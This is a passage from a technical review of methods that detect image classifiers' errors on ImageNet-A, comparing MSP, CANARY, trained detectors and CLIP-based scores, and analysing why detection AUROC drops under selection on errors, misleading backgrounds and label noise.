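| Deep kNN, ViT-B/16 | 0.477–0.510 | 0.534 | 0.500 | 0.481 |
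| MDS, ViT-B/16 | 0.371–0.458 | 0.353 | 0.800 | 0.468 |

MSP, fDBD, TrustScore and RMDS++ all rank ResNet-50's answers fairly well on every set except ImageNet-A, where they lose that ability.

ReAct's scores with this ResNet-50, a convolutional network, are strongly reversed on every set, and are closest to chance on ImageNet-A. With ViT-B/16, a transformer, it averages 0.771. These results don't fit Shin and Kim's explanation for the uneven results of activation shaping, which is that the methods were tuned on convolutional networks and then fail on transformers. The cause could be an activation cap that doesn't suit this ResNet-50 checkpoint, in which case another ResNet-50 might give a very different result.

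Deep kNN also failed with ViT-B/16, scoring near 0.5 on every set. Heng and Soh saw a similar failure with their ResNet-50. On their measure, where lower is better, a nearest-neighbour method scored 1.08 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, slightly worse than chance. With EVA, a large transformer, the same method scored 0.321, not far behind MSP's 0.256.

MDS with ViT-B/16 fits neither description, because it scores below chance on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and every group of corruptions but reaches 0.800 on ObjectNet. Shin and Kim don't explain the difference, which could come from ObjectNet's photographs or from a difference in how the two experiments were run. This uncertainty makes the low scores hard to interpret.

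A tester can avoid most of this uncertainty by first running each detector on the ordinary validation photographs of ImageNet-A's 200 classes. If a detector ranks answers no better than chance on those photographs, its ImageNet-A result provides no evidence about natural adversarial images.

### Adding a second signal to MSP

Since MSP is hard to beat alone, some methods keep it and add information from the features. SIRC does this with

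score = −(1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−b × (S − a)))

where S is a second score, such as the sum of the absolute feature values. The constants come from ordinary images: a is three standard deviations below the mean of S, and b is one divided by the standard deviation. For an image with an average S, the second bracket is 1.05, so MSP decides the ranking almost alone. If S is five standard deviations below the mean, the bracket is 8.4. The alligator picture, with an MSP of 0.69, would score −0.33 in one case and −2.6 in the other.

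Shin and Kim tested SIRC with this feature size and with ViM's residual, the part of the features outside the main directions. On ImageNet-A, neither version's AUROC differed from MSP's by more than 0.006 on any of the six backbones. This may be because few of its photographs have a feature size or residual unusual enough to affect the ranking.

Adding a second signal can also make a detector worse. In *ShiftGuard*, the distance between features alone detected errors with an AUROC of 0.822, but adding it to a combination of MSP and entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.923 to 0.881 and raised the AURC by 59%. Shin and Kim found a similar effect with kernel PCA, which measures how poorly a set of main directions reconstructs an image's features. Multiplying MSP by a score based on this reconstruction error lowered the average AUROC by 0.056 to 0.106. A weighted combination did much less harm but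 still performed worse than MSP alone in six of eight cases.

Heng and Soh had more success with a distance designed for finding errors. They measured how close an image lies to training images that the classifier got right and subtracted its closeness to those it got wrong. This difference approximates the ideal ratio p_c/p_w. For their ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, it improved the nearest-neighbour score from 1.08 to 0.493. Adding it to the logit margin improved the margin's score only from 0.201 to 0.195, and the Mahalanobis version reached 0.189.

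### What MSP leaves out

Shin and Kim base CANARY on the argument that MSP loses information. ViT-B/16 describes an image with 768 features, and MSP reduces them to one number. Around any given image, small changes to the features alter MSP fastest in one direction and leave it almost unchanged in the 767 dimensions at right angles to that direction.

The toy classifier shows the effect with two features. Raising the alligator picture's texture from 2 to 2.073 and its outline from 1 to 1.1 changes all three logits, but the MSP stays at 0.69.

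This argument has limited force because it applies to any smooth score that is a single number, including energy and most distances. Shin and Kim accept that it shows only where extra information could lie. ResNet-50 places a stricter limit on logit-based detectors. Its final layer turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on any logit, and these detectors cannot pick up changes along them.

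To find out which missing information helps, the researchers built many distance scores that varied in how they separated the main directions from the rest, how they measured distance, and whether they compared an image with its predicted class or with the whole training set. The choice of comparison group mattered most. Used alone on ViT-B/16's ordinary validation answers, comparison with the predicted class raised the AUROC by about 0.056.

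After Shin and Kim combined each score with MSP, that advantage shrank to about 0.002. They call this conditional redundancy, meaning that the distances mostly measured how clearly an image belonged to one class, which MSP already reflects. On ImageNet-A, however, distance from the predicted class improved on MSP with every backbone, while distance from the whole training set helped less and made the ranking worse with ViT-B/16.

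### CANARY step by step

CANARY computes its score in four steps:

1. **Residual.** Take the training images that the classifier got right and find the 512 main directions in which their features vary (the principal components). Subtract the average features from those of the new image and remove the part that lies along these directions. The remainder, r(x), has 256 dimensions for ViT-B/16 and 1,536 for ResNet-50.
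2. **Distance.** Among correctly classified training images of the predicted class, find the one whose residual is the 100th closest to r(x), and record the distance.
3. **Percentiles.** Let s_r be the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Let s_m be the share of them with an MSP no higher than the new image's. Both now run from 0 to 1, and higher means more typical of a right answer.
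4. **Combination.** Compute w × ln(s_m) + (1 − w) × ln(s_r), where w is the weight on MSP.

Suppose image A has s_m = 0.4 and s_r = 0.1, and image B has s_m = 0.3 and s_r = 0.8. A's MSP is a little higher than B's, but A's features are unusual for its predicted class. With w = 0.95, A scores −0.99 and B scores −1.15, so A ranks higher, as it would by MSP alone. With w = 0.70, A scores −1.33 and B scores −0.91, so B ranks higher.

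The nearest-neighbour distance was the best or nearly the best detector on all six backbones. It does not assume that the residuals follow a particular distribution. A Gaussian model with a separate spread for each class did well on ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, where the residuals within each class roughly follow a bell curve, but poorly on Swin-B and the convolutional networks, where extreme values are much more common.

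Removing the main directions has very little effect. When Shin and Kim varied the number removed from none to 90%, the combined score's average AUROC changed by at most 0.0021 on any main backbone. They explain that the main directions repeat what MSP already reflects, so leaving them in does no harm. The results therefore don't show that the residual works better than the full features, though they give stronger support to the comparison with the predicted class.

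For ViT-B/16, CANARY's stored residuals take up about 0.6 GB, and scoring one image adds only about 50 microseconds on a desktop graphics card.

### Small gains, and least where MSP is weakest

CANARY improved on MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-A with every backbone in the table, by 0.002 to 0.016.

| Backbone | MSP's AUROC on ordinary ImageNet | Weight on MSP | CANARY's gain on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
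| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.016 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.011 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.014 |
| DINOv2 | 0.874 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.884 | 0.95 | 0.003 |

CANARY's gains are larger on backbones where MSP ranks ordinary photographs less well, a pattern that Shin and Kim call the headroom law. For example, they compared two versions of ViT-B/16 with different fine-tuning. Averaged across the 77 shifted tests, CANARY gained 0.0042 on the version with the weaker MSP and 0.0008 on the other. Shin and Kim observed the pattern across nine backbones but did not derive it mathematically.

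CANARY sets the weight of MSP using ordinary photographs, where ResNet-50's MSP does well. It therefore relies almost entirely on ResNet-50's MSP on ImageNet-A too, where that MSP no longer works and is by far the weakest of any classifier's. Giving the distance more weight might not help, since TrustScore, which also compares an image with its predicted class, tends to rank ResNet-50's wrong answers above its correct ones on ImageNet-A.

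CANARY's main strength is that it rarely does worse than MSP. In 77 tests on each of five backbones, its AUROC matched or exceeded MSP's in 379 of 385 cases, and its largest loss was 0.0002. SIRC with the residual lost up to 0.039, and TrustScore lost up to 0.133. However, all but ten of the 385 cases use corrupted images. On ImageNet-A itself, CANARY ranked first on two of the five main backbones, third on two and fourth on ResNet-50.

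Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY also misses some errors. If a photograph of an alligator has features typical of cliffs in every respect, the distance is small and the MSP is high, so the detector accepts the wrong answer. They argue that many ImageNet-A photographs leave some trace in the residual, because CANARY still improves on MSP on that dataset. The gains of 0.011 to 0.016 with Swin-B, ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B4 support this better than ResNet-50's gain of 0.002, which is too small to show whether its mistakes leave a useful trace.

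## Results for trained detectors and vision-language models

Another way to detect a classifier's errors is to train a second network to predict them. The developer runs the classifier on labelled images, records which answers were right, and trains the second network on those records. Such detectors can beat MSP by a wide margin on images like those they were trained on. The papers introducing the five detectors described here report tests on other kinds of shift, but not on ImageNet-A. The direct results on ImageNet-A are for vision-language models such as CLIP, for which MSP's error detection worsens much less than it does for ResNet-50.

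### Learning from right and wrong answers

Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, train a detector in the usual way. They label an image 1 if the classifier's answer matches the true class and 0 otherwise, and they keep the classifier frozen. The detector is a second network with its own ViT-B/16 or ResNet-50 backbone. It maps the image to a single number z and estimates the probability that the classifier's answer is right as p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

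Training adjusts the detector's weights to lower the average loss, a number that measures how bad its estimates are. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is −ln(p) when the classifier is right and −ln(1 − p) when it is wrong, where p is the detector's estimate of the probability that the classifier is right. If the classifier labels the alligator picture "cliff", an estimate of 0.9 has a loss of 2.30, and an estimate of 0.2 has a loss of 0.22.

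Detectors are hard to train mainly because good classifiers make few errors to learn from. In Luo and colleagues' ImageNet example, about 16% of the answers were wrong. A detector that gave every answer p = 0.84 would have a fairly low average loss of 0.44 and, at a threshold of 0.5, would be right 84% of the time, but its AUROC would be only 0.5. Detectors trained with cross-entropy and two other existing losses came close to this, accepting nearly all the right answers and nearly all the wrong ones. A higher threshold might have helped, because a detector can give every answer a p above 0.5 and still rank right answers above wrong ones.

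One remedy is to give errors more weight in training. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the loss on each error by ln(1 + right answers/wrong answers), which would be 1.83 in this example. *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (Han and Zhang, 2025) fills each training batch with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Luo and colleagues changed the loss itself. Their steep slope loss for a right answer is

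exp(−αz/(1 + |z|)) − exp(−α)

The loss for correct answers falls to 0 as z rises. The loss for wrong answers is its mirror image with a separate α, so a developer can make one slope steeper than the other. Unlike cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, this loss can't exceed exp(α) − exp(−α), which is 2.35 when α is 1.

The choice of training images matters too. Luo and colleagues used ImageNet's training images, which the classifier had already learned from. In *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019) instead trained their detector on a fifth of the ImageNet validation set, because the classifier's outputs on images it has learned from may differ from its outputs on new ones. Their classifier was 81% accurate, so it made only about 1,900 errors on those 10,000 images.

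### Comparing a picture with its mirror image

Bahat and colleagues started from the observation that a classifier's probabilities tend to stay stable under small changes to the picture when the answer is right, and to shift when it is wrong. Their simplest detector needs no training. It mirrors the picture, runs the classifier again, and measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

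sum over all classes of p(class) × ln(p(class)/q(class))

Here p is the set of class probabilities for the original picture, and q is the set for the mirrored one. The classifier gives the alligator picture probabilities of 0.69 for "cliff", 0.25 for "alligator" and 0.06 for "lynx". If it gives the mirrored version 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, the divergence is 0.33, which suggests an error. If it gives the mirrored version 0.66, 0.27 and 0.07, the divergence is 0.002, and the detector would accept "cliff" although it is wrong.

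The trained version makes five altered copies of each picture, using changes such as mirroring, altered contrast and slight blur. It takes the logits for the original picture's top 20 classes from the original and the five copies, and feeds these 120 logits to a small network with two hidden layers of 30 units. On the remaining ImageNet validation images, MSP had an AUROC of 0.842, the untrained divergence 0.852 and the trained network 0.875. On CIFAR-10, training the classifier on mirrored images made no meaningful difference to the detector, although this common practice might be expected to make the signal from mirroring useless.

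The method may not work as well on ImageNet-A. Half of the crops used to filter its photographs were usually mirrored, so mirroring a surviving photograph tends to leave the classifier's answer wrong, though the wrong label may change.

A related score, which measures how much the class probabilities vary across 64 altered versions of an image, also failed with CLIP. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), its AUROC was 0.529 on a set of flower photographs and 0.434 on images of human actions. Dong, Liu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's predictions barely change between versions, even when the predictions are wrong.

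### Mentor models

Han and Zhang call the classifier a "mentee" and the detector a "mentor". The mentor takes the image as input, but not the mentee's output. Its backbone, a ResNet-50 or a ViT already trained on ImageNet, feeds two small networks. One approximates the mentee's probabilities for all the classes, and the other predicts whether the mentee classified the image correctly.

Training starts with imitation and moves towards error detection. The total loss is

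α × (loss on right or wrong) + (1 − α) × (loss on imitation)

where α = (n/N)^q for epoch n of N. With q = 3, the value for ResNet-50 mentors on ImageNet, α is only 0.125 halfway through training. Imitation helped. Without it, the mentors' average accuracy fell from 64.9% to 59.3% on CIFAR-10, and from 63.1% to 61.8% on ImageNet.

Han and Zhang trained separate mentors on the mentee's answers to ordinary images, corrupted images, and images with computed perturbations. They used 70% of the original pictures for training and kept the rest, with all their altered versions, for testing. Mentors trained on perturbed images did best on average across all three kinds of image, and ViT mentors did better than ResNet-50 mentors. Small perturbations worked best, perhaps because they leave an image close to the boundary between a right and a wrong answer.

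These findings led to SuperMentor, a ViT trained only on the mentee's answers to images with one type of small perturbation. The table shows its results for a ResNet-50 mentee on ImageNet. Each score is the average of the share of right answers SuperMentor accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

| Test images | MSP, threshold 0.7 | Steep slope loss | SuperMentor |
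|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.5% | 68.6% | 73.3% |
| Four corruptions | 73.2% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| Four attacks | 56.1% | 64.8% | 71.6% |
| Average over all 25 tests | 65.1% | 66.7% | 70.4% |

SuperMentor has the best average only because of its results on attacked images. Twelve of the 25 tests use such images, some of them made with the type of attack SuperMentor was trained on. MSP does better on ordinary images and on each of the four corruptions. ImageNet-A contains no computed perturbations, so SuperMentor's advantage may not carry over to it.

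SuperMentor did worse on other new images, scoring about 70% on pictures with swapped backgrounds, 62.6% on sketches and 62.2% on ImageNet-R. Han and Zhang give no MSP figures for these sets, so it isn't clear whether 62% is good.

SuperMentor was also tested on "natural adversarial samples", which here means test images that both a ResNet-50 and a ViT got wrong, not ImageNet-A photographs. It flagged 1,750 of the 2,225 ordinary images in this group, or 78.7%. Since every answer in the group is wrong, a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

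Most mentors worked nearly as well on a mentee they had not been trained on, which suggests that ResNet-50 and ViT often fail on the same images. That may not hold on ImageNet-A, where one classifier can misclassify almost every image while another gets most of them right. A mentor that receives only the image would have to learn which images are hard for which classifier.

### How CLIP classifies a photograph

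CLIP consists of one network for images and one for text. Its developers trained them together on 400 million pairs of images and captions, so that an image and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To use CLIP as a classifier, a tester writes a phrase such as "a photo of a cliff" for each class. CLIP measures the cosine similarity s between the image and each phrase, and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

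p(class) = exp(s of that class/τ) / sum of exp(s/τ) over all classes

This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples. The temperature τ matters because the similarities are close together. Suppose the alligator picture has a similarity of 0.27 with "cliff", 0.26 with "alligator" and 0.22 with "lynx". At τ = 0.01 the probabilities are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. At τ = 1 they are 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. The answer is "cliff" both times, but the MSP drops from 0.73 to 0.34.

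The temperature also affects how MSP ranks images. At τ = 0.01, MSP depends mostly on the gap between the top class's score and the next-highest scores. At τ = 1, it depends mostly on how far the top score is above the average over all classes, so one other class with a similar score hardly lowers it.

### Detectors trained for CLIP

ViLU, a detector by Lafon and colleagues, uses a small network to estimate the probability of error from CLIP's embedding of the image, its embedding of the predicted class name, and an average of all the class-name embeddings weighted by their relevance to the image. With CLIP ViT-B/32 on ordinary ImageNet images, ViLU had an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.808 for MSP.

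Most of the gain came from giving the detector CLIP's predicted class name. With the image alone, the detector's AUROC was 0.787, which is worse than MSP's. Adding the class name raised it to 0.888, and adding the blend brought it to 0.895.

ViLU's advantage over MSP nearly disappears on datasets it was not trained on. When Lafon and colleagues trained it separately on each of 13 datasets, its average FPR95 was about 30%, compared with 71% for MSP. When they trained it only on CC12M, a large collection of captioned web images, and tested it on 12 of the 13 datasets, its average FPR95 was 68.6%, compared with 70.5% for MSP, and it did worse than MSP on four of the 12. A detector trained on ordinary ImageNet images could similarly lose its advantage on ImageNet-A.

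*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) aims to make the basis for the detector's decisions easier to inspect. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites CLIP's features as 49,152 numbers, most of them near zero, each of which may stand for a recognisable concept. The detector keeps the 300 largest numbers and uses them to classify each answer as right, wrong on a clean image, wrong on a corrupted image, or wrong on an attacked image. On wrong answers, class-specific concepts tended to weaken and ambiguous or style-related ones to strengthen.

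FailSAE had an AUROC of 0.814 on ImageNet with CLIP ViT-B/16 when the three kinds of error were treated as one, higher than SuperMentor and the steep slope loss. The test pools clean, corrupted and attacked images, so a detector can raise its score by recognising attacks even if it ranks answers to clean photographs poorly. The four baselines do not include MSP, so it is unclear whether the extra training was worthwhile.

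| Trained detector | Images used to test it |
|---|---|
| Bahat and colleagues | Ordinary ImageNet and smaller datasets; attacked images |
| Steep slope loss | Ordinary ImageNet; stylised and attacked versions of its validation images |
| SuperMentor | Ordinary, corrupted and attacked ImageNet; ImageNet-R; sketches; swapped backgrounds |
| ViLU | 13 labelled datasets, including ordinary ImageNet; three caption datasets |
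| FailSAE | Ordinary, corrupted and attacked ImageNet and CIFAR |

None of these tests uses ImageNet-A. The closest is a test by Hendrycks and colleagues in which a trained confidence branch scored below chance on ImageNet-O.

### CLIP's confidence on ImageNet-A

Zeng et al. did test on ImageNet-A, but they tuned the classifier instead of training a separate detector. They used an existing technique called prompt learning, replacing the fixed words in CLIP's phrases with 16 adjustable lists of numbers and training these on up to 16 images per class. They also added artificial mistakes by cropping each training image at random several times, taking the crop that matched the class name least well, and training the classifier to be less confident about it. They still used plain MSP as the detector score.

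The table compares their AUROCs for CLIP ViT-B/16 with those of Dong and colleagues, who tested the same model without tuning it. CoOp is prompt learning without the artificial mistakes. Maximum concept matching (MCM) is a version of MSP that normally uses τ = 1.

| Score | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, Zeng et al. | 0.697 | 0.725 |
| Untuned, MCM, Dong and colleagues | 0.697 | 0.720 |
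| Untuned, MSP at τ = 0.01, Dong and colleagues | 0.810 | 0.767 |
| CoOp, 16 images per class, Zeng et al. | 0.828 | 0.772 |
| Full method, 16 images per class, Zeng et al. | 0.831 | 0.774 |

In Zeng et al.'s results, the untuned model unexpectedly does better on ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet, and tuning greatly improves its performance on ordinary ImageNet. Temperature probably explains both results. Zeng et al. state a default of τ = 1, and their untuned results closely match Dong and colleagues' results for MCM. At τ = 0.01, the untuned model already reaches an AUROC of 0.810 on ImageNet and 0.767 on ImageNet-A, so tuning seems to add only about 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. Zeng et al. may not have used one temperature throughout, since their untuned AUROC on ImageNet-R is 0.870, close to the 0.875 that Dong and colleagues report for MSP and far from the 0.805 they report for MCM.

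The artificial mistakes added only 0.002 over CoOp on each set. On ImageNet-A, a different sample of photographs could change the result by much more than that.

On natural adversarial images, the AUROC of Zeng et al.'s tuned model falls by 0.057, compared with 0.322 for Shin and Kim's ResNet-50, so Zeng et al.'s claim that all methods suffer a "severe performance drop" seems too strong. The tuned model's AURC looks much worse, rising from 0.101 to 0.280, but much of that rise reflects lower accuracy. Subtracting e-AURC from AURC gives the best possible AURC, which implies that the model classified about 51% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with 72% of ImageNet. Dividing e-AURC by its chance level removes most of the effect of accuracy. The result is 0.24 on ImageNet and 0.38 on ImageNet-A, where 0 is perfect and 1 is chance, so the ranking gets worse but remains much better than chance.

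The classes also differ, because the baseline is all of ImageNet instead of ordinary photographs of ImageNet-A's 200 classes. Zeng et al. don't say whether CLIP chose among 200 class names or all 1,000 when they tested it on ImageNet-A.

Their results on ImageNet-O, with AUROCs of up to 0.764, are harder to interpret. Almost every answer on that set should be wrong, but the AURC figures imply that the untuned model got about 37% right, so the test must have used different labels.

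### Checking the answer against reference photographs

Dong and colleagues' own method, TrustVLM, needs labelled examples but no training. For each class, it averages the features of 16 photographs, usually extracted with DINOv2, to make a prototype. It then adds CLIP's MSP to the cosine similarity between the new image and the prototype of the predicted class. If CLIP labels an alligator "cliff" with an MSP of 0.73, but the image's similarity to the cliff prototype is only 0.10, the score is 0.83. A correct prediction with an MSP of 0.55 and a similarity of 0.60 scores 1.15 and ranks higher.

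They tested three models on ImageNet-A, including SigLIP, which resembles CLIP but learned with a different loss.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | MSP, ImageNet | MSP, ImageNet-A | TrustVLM, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.730 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 50.1% | 0.810 | 0.767 | 0.792 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 47.6% | 0.838 | 0.793 | 0.821 |

On ImageNet-A, the AUROC of MSP falls by only 0.04 to 0.05 for the two transformers and stays higher than for any backbone Shin and Kim tested. It falls most for CLIP's ResNet-50, but is still 0.667, compared with 0.554 for the ResNet-50 in Shin and Kim's tests. MSP therefore doesn't necessarily fall close to chance with a ResNet-50 backbone. The comparison is inexact because CLIP's version has a somewhat modified design as well as different training data.

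TrustVLM improves on MSP with all three models, but these gains depend on labelled photographs from ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A has no training split, so Dong and colleagues made the prototypes from some of its images and tested on the rest. Some of the photographs are frames of the same animal, which could make a prototype unusually similar to a test image.

A stricter test with CLIP ViT-B/16 used prototypes made from ordinary ImageNet training images. TrustVLM still beat MSP on ordinary ImageNet, by 0.831 to 0.810, and on sketches, by 0.824 to 0.808. On ImageNet-A it scored 0.759, slightly below the 0.761 that MSP scored alone.

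## Finding out why a detector has lost its signal

When Shin and Kim tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A instead of ordinary photographs, the AUROC of MSP fell from 0.876 to 0.554. At least five causes could produce such a fall, and the AUROC alone can't distinguish them. Some are weaknesses that would also matter in real use, while others come from how the test set was built.

### What AUROC needs

Let S_right be the score of a randomly drawn right answer in the test set, and S_wrong the score of a randomly drawn wrong one. Then

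AUROC = P(S_right > S_wrong) + ½ × P(S_right = S_wrong)

If right and wrong answers have the same distribution of scores, the AUROC is exactly 0.5. For a detector to be useful, right answers must usually score higher than wrong ones. The AUROC can be 0.5 even when the two distributions don't overlap, for example if every right answer scores 0.6, while half the wrong ones score 0.4 and half score 0.8.

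The score distributions for right and wrong answers both depend on which images are in the test set, so removing images can change the AUROC even if the classifier and detector stay the same. Suppose a filter keeps a right answer with score s with probability k_right(s), and a wrong one with probability k_wrong(s). The ratio of right to wrong answers at that score is then multiplied by k_right(s)/k_wrong(s). If neither probability depends on the score, the AUROC doesn't change, however many right answers the filter discards. It falls if the filter is more likely to discard right answers with high scores than those with low scores.

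A tester can start by plotting four histograms of the scores, one each for right and wrong answers on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes and on ImageNet-A. They show whether confidence has fallen for the right answers or risen for the wrong ones. Miscalibration can shift all the scores without changing their ranking, so it is not one of the causes considered here.

### Selection on errors

Picking images that one classifier got wrong changes the score distributions of every classifier that resembles it. A small example shows how.

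A classifier chooses between two classes. Its margin is the score of the true class minus the score of the other, so a positive margin means a right answer. Its confidence is the absolute value of the margin. The filter model has margins from −2.5 to 5.5 on nine equally common kinds of image. A second classifier's margin differs from the filter model's by −2, 0 or +2, each equally often.

| Filter model's margin | Second classifier's margins | After filtering |
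|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | −4.5, −2.5, −0.5 | Kept |
| −1.5 | −3.5, −1.5, 0.5 | Kept |
| −0.5 | −2.5, −0.5, 1.5 | Kept |
| 0.5 | −1.5, 0.5, 2.5 | Removed |
| 1.5 | −0.5, 1.5, 3.5 | Removed |
| 2.5 | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 | Removed |
| 3.5 | 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 | Removed |
| 4.5 | 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 | Removed |
| 5.5 | 3.5, 5.5, 7.5 | Removed |

The second classifier gets 18 of the 27 cases right and 9 wrong, which makes 162 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 110 of these pairs, counting ties as half, so the AUROC is 0.68. On the images that the filter model got wrong, the second classifier has 2 right answers and 7 wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in only 3.5 of those 14 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25.

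The two right answers that remain have margins of only 0.5 and 1.5. The filter model narrowly got both images wrong, and the second classifier happened to get them right. The filter has removed all of the second classifier's confident right answers, because the filter model also got those images right. Most of the second classifier's wrong answers remain, including the confident ones at −4.5 and −3.5. Its average confidence drops from 3.2 to 1.0 on right answers and rises from 1.9 to 2.2 on wrong ones.

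The filter model itself has no right answers left, so its AUROC on the filtered set is undefined.

The example simplifies a lot. It has only two classes, so a classifier that gives the true class a low probability must be confident in the other one. With 200 classes, the classifier can instead split its probability among several wrong labels, which gives a low MSP, so real AUROCs need not drop to 0.25. The example also spaces the margins evenly, assumes that the two models differ by the same amounts on every kind of image, and leaves out the ten crops, the human selection and the 15% rule. Applying that rule would make matters worse. If the margins are gaps between logits, a margin of −1.5 gives the true class a probability of 18%, so the rule would keep only the images at −2.5, all of which the second classifier gets wrong.

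Shin and Kim's results fit this account in one respect. Their ResNet-50 classified a few ImageNet-A photographs correctly, and six detectors based on distances between features tended to rank those correct answers below the wrong ones. If the correct answers are near misses, their features probably lie far from those typical of their class, and a distance score would rank them low. With ConvNeXt-B, none of the 20 detectors scored below 0.5. But Shin and Kim don't compare ResNet-50's correct answers with the margins of the original filter networks, so the link is a conjecture.

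Ordinary ImageNet photographs allow a more direct check, because a tester can apply the selection without changing the source of the images. The tester runs a standard ResNet-50 on the validation set, discards every image it classifies correctly, and computes another classifier's AUROC on the rest. If the AUROC falls about as far as it does on ImageNet-A, selection is enough to explain the drop. Guo used a similar filter to study label errors. It left 11,518 images, 27.6% of them mislabeled. Removing those would leave about 8,300, enough for a precise AUROC.

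### Backgrounds that point to the wrong class

A cue that usually helps a classifier, such as background or texture, can also mislead it. Suppose the background adds 3 points to the class it normally accompanies, and the object adds 1, 2, 3.5 or 4.5 points to the true class, depending on how clearly it shows. When the background fits the object, the true class's margins are 4, 5, 6.5 and 7.5, and the classifier gets every image right. When the background fits another class, the margins are −2, −1, 0.5 and 1.5, so the classifier gets two images right and two wrong. The AUROC is then 0.25, because the misleading background raises confidence in the wrong answers and lowers it in the right ones.

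This calculation involves no filter model, so an AUROC below 0.5 does not prove that selection on errors is the cause.

There is good evidence that backgrounds cause mistakes on ImageNet-A. Besides their cropping experiments, Li and colleagues tested object-detection models, which locate objects as well as naming them. These were much more accurate than the corresponding plain classifiers, and one that used EfficientNet-B7 reached 53.95%. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) reports a smaller effect. Showing a ResNet-50 only the foreground of each ImageNet-A picture raised its accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. Networks that learned their features without labels did worse on the foreground-only pictures, but training them on images with altered backgrounds substantially improved their accuracy on ImageNet-A.

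These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show that misleading backgrounds make wrong answers more confident than right ones, which would lower the AUROC.

To check that, a tester can crop each picture to its object and compute the AUROC again, using a classifier that played no part in the filtering. Any change to a picture can turn a narrowly wrong answer into a right one, so the test needs a control that keeps the background, such as mirroring the picture or shifting it slightly. If the AUROC recovers after cropping but not after mirroring, the background probably caused the loss of signal. For confidence intervals, the tester should resample all versions of a photograph together, as Movahhedrad and colleagues did with their corrupted images.

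### A narrower range of difficulty

On ordinary photographs, a detector can do well just by separating easy images from hard ones. Suppose half the images are easy, and the classifier gets 95% right, always with the same high confidence. The other half are hard, and it gets 50% right, always with the same low confidence. Within each half, confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC over all the images is still 0.78, because most right answers are on easy images and most wrong ones are on hard images. If a tester keeps only the hard half, the AUROC drops to 0.5, although neither the classifier nor the detector has changed.

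ImageNet-A keeps only the hardest pictures, so some loss of this kind is likely. The choice of classes may add to it. Shin and Kim found that classes whose features vary more, after the main directions of variation are removed, also tend to have higher error rates, with a rank correlation between 0.44 and 0.64 for the six backbones they tested. Part of a distance detector's success on ordinary ImageNet may therefore come from recognising difficult classes. Hendrycks and colleagues left many easily confused classes out of ImageNet-A, which probably reduces the differences in difficulty between classes. Computing the AUROC on ordinary photographs separately within each class would show how much of the signal comes from differences between classes.

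A narrower range can lower the AUROC to 0.5, but it can't reliably reverse the ranking unless the detector also ranks hard ordinary images in reverse. Something else must have made the distance detectors perform below chance with ResNet-50.

To test for this cause, one can group ordinary photographs by difficulty and compute the detector's AUROC within each group. The measure of difficulty should come from people or from the picture itself, such as how often annotators disagree about the image or how small the object is. Counting how many other classifiers fail on an image would again select images by classifier error.

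Tests on noisy photographs can help show whether a detector has lost its signal because the images span a narrow range of difficulty or because the classifier's accuracy is low, since noise makes every image harder without selecting the hardest ones. Over the noise tests in ImageNet-C, MSP had an average AUROC of 0.852 with Shin and Kim's ResNet-50. The tester could add enough noise to lower the classifier's accuracy to about 4%, roughly its level on ImageNet-A, and see whether the AUROC stays high.

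### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Wrong labels turn some right answers into counted errors. Such answers often have high confidence, so they pull the AUROC down.

Let m be the share of counted errors that are really right answers. Let A be the AUROC the detector would have without them, and B the probability that a counted right answer scores above one of these false errors. Then

measured AUROC = (1 − m) × A + m × B

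If the false errors score like other right answers, B is 0.5, and m would have to be about 86% to bring ResNet-50's AUROC down from 0.876 to 0.554. In Guo's blind check of ImageNet-A, only about 10% of the labels that the volunteer could judge were wrong. The AUROC would still be 0.79 even if the classifier had named the object correctly in every photograph in that 10%, and each one outscored every counted right answer. Wrong labels could explain the whole drop only if all the photographs that the volunteer couldn't judge were also mislabelled, and the classifier was right about every one of them with very high confidence.

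Labels matter much more for strong classifiers, which make few errors.

A tester can check for the effect of wrong labels by showing a person the classifier's most confident errors, mixed with an equal number of randomly chosen errors, and hiding the classifier's answers. If wrong labels are more common among the confident errors, they are lowering the AUROC, and the tester can correct the labels and recompute it. A quicker method is to drop every image on which other strong models contradict the label, but that would also remove correctly labeled images that those models get wrong, which is another form of selection.

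### Detectors that recognise easy images

On the ordinary photographs used to fit a detector, most of the classifier's answers are right, and many of its mistakes are on unusual pictures. The detector can therefore do well by scoring how ordinary a picture looks. Almost every picture in ImageNet-A is unusual, including the ones the classifier gets right, so this score does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

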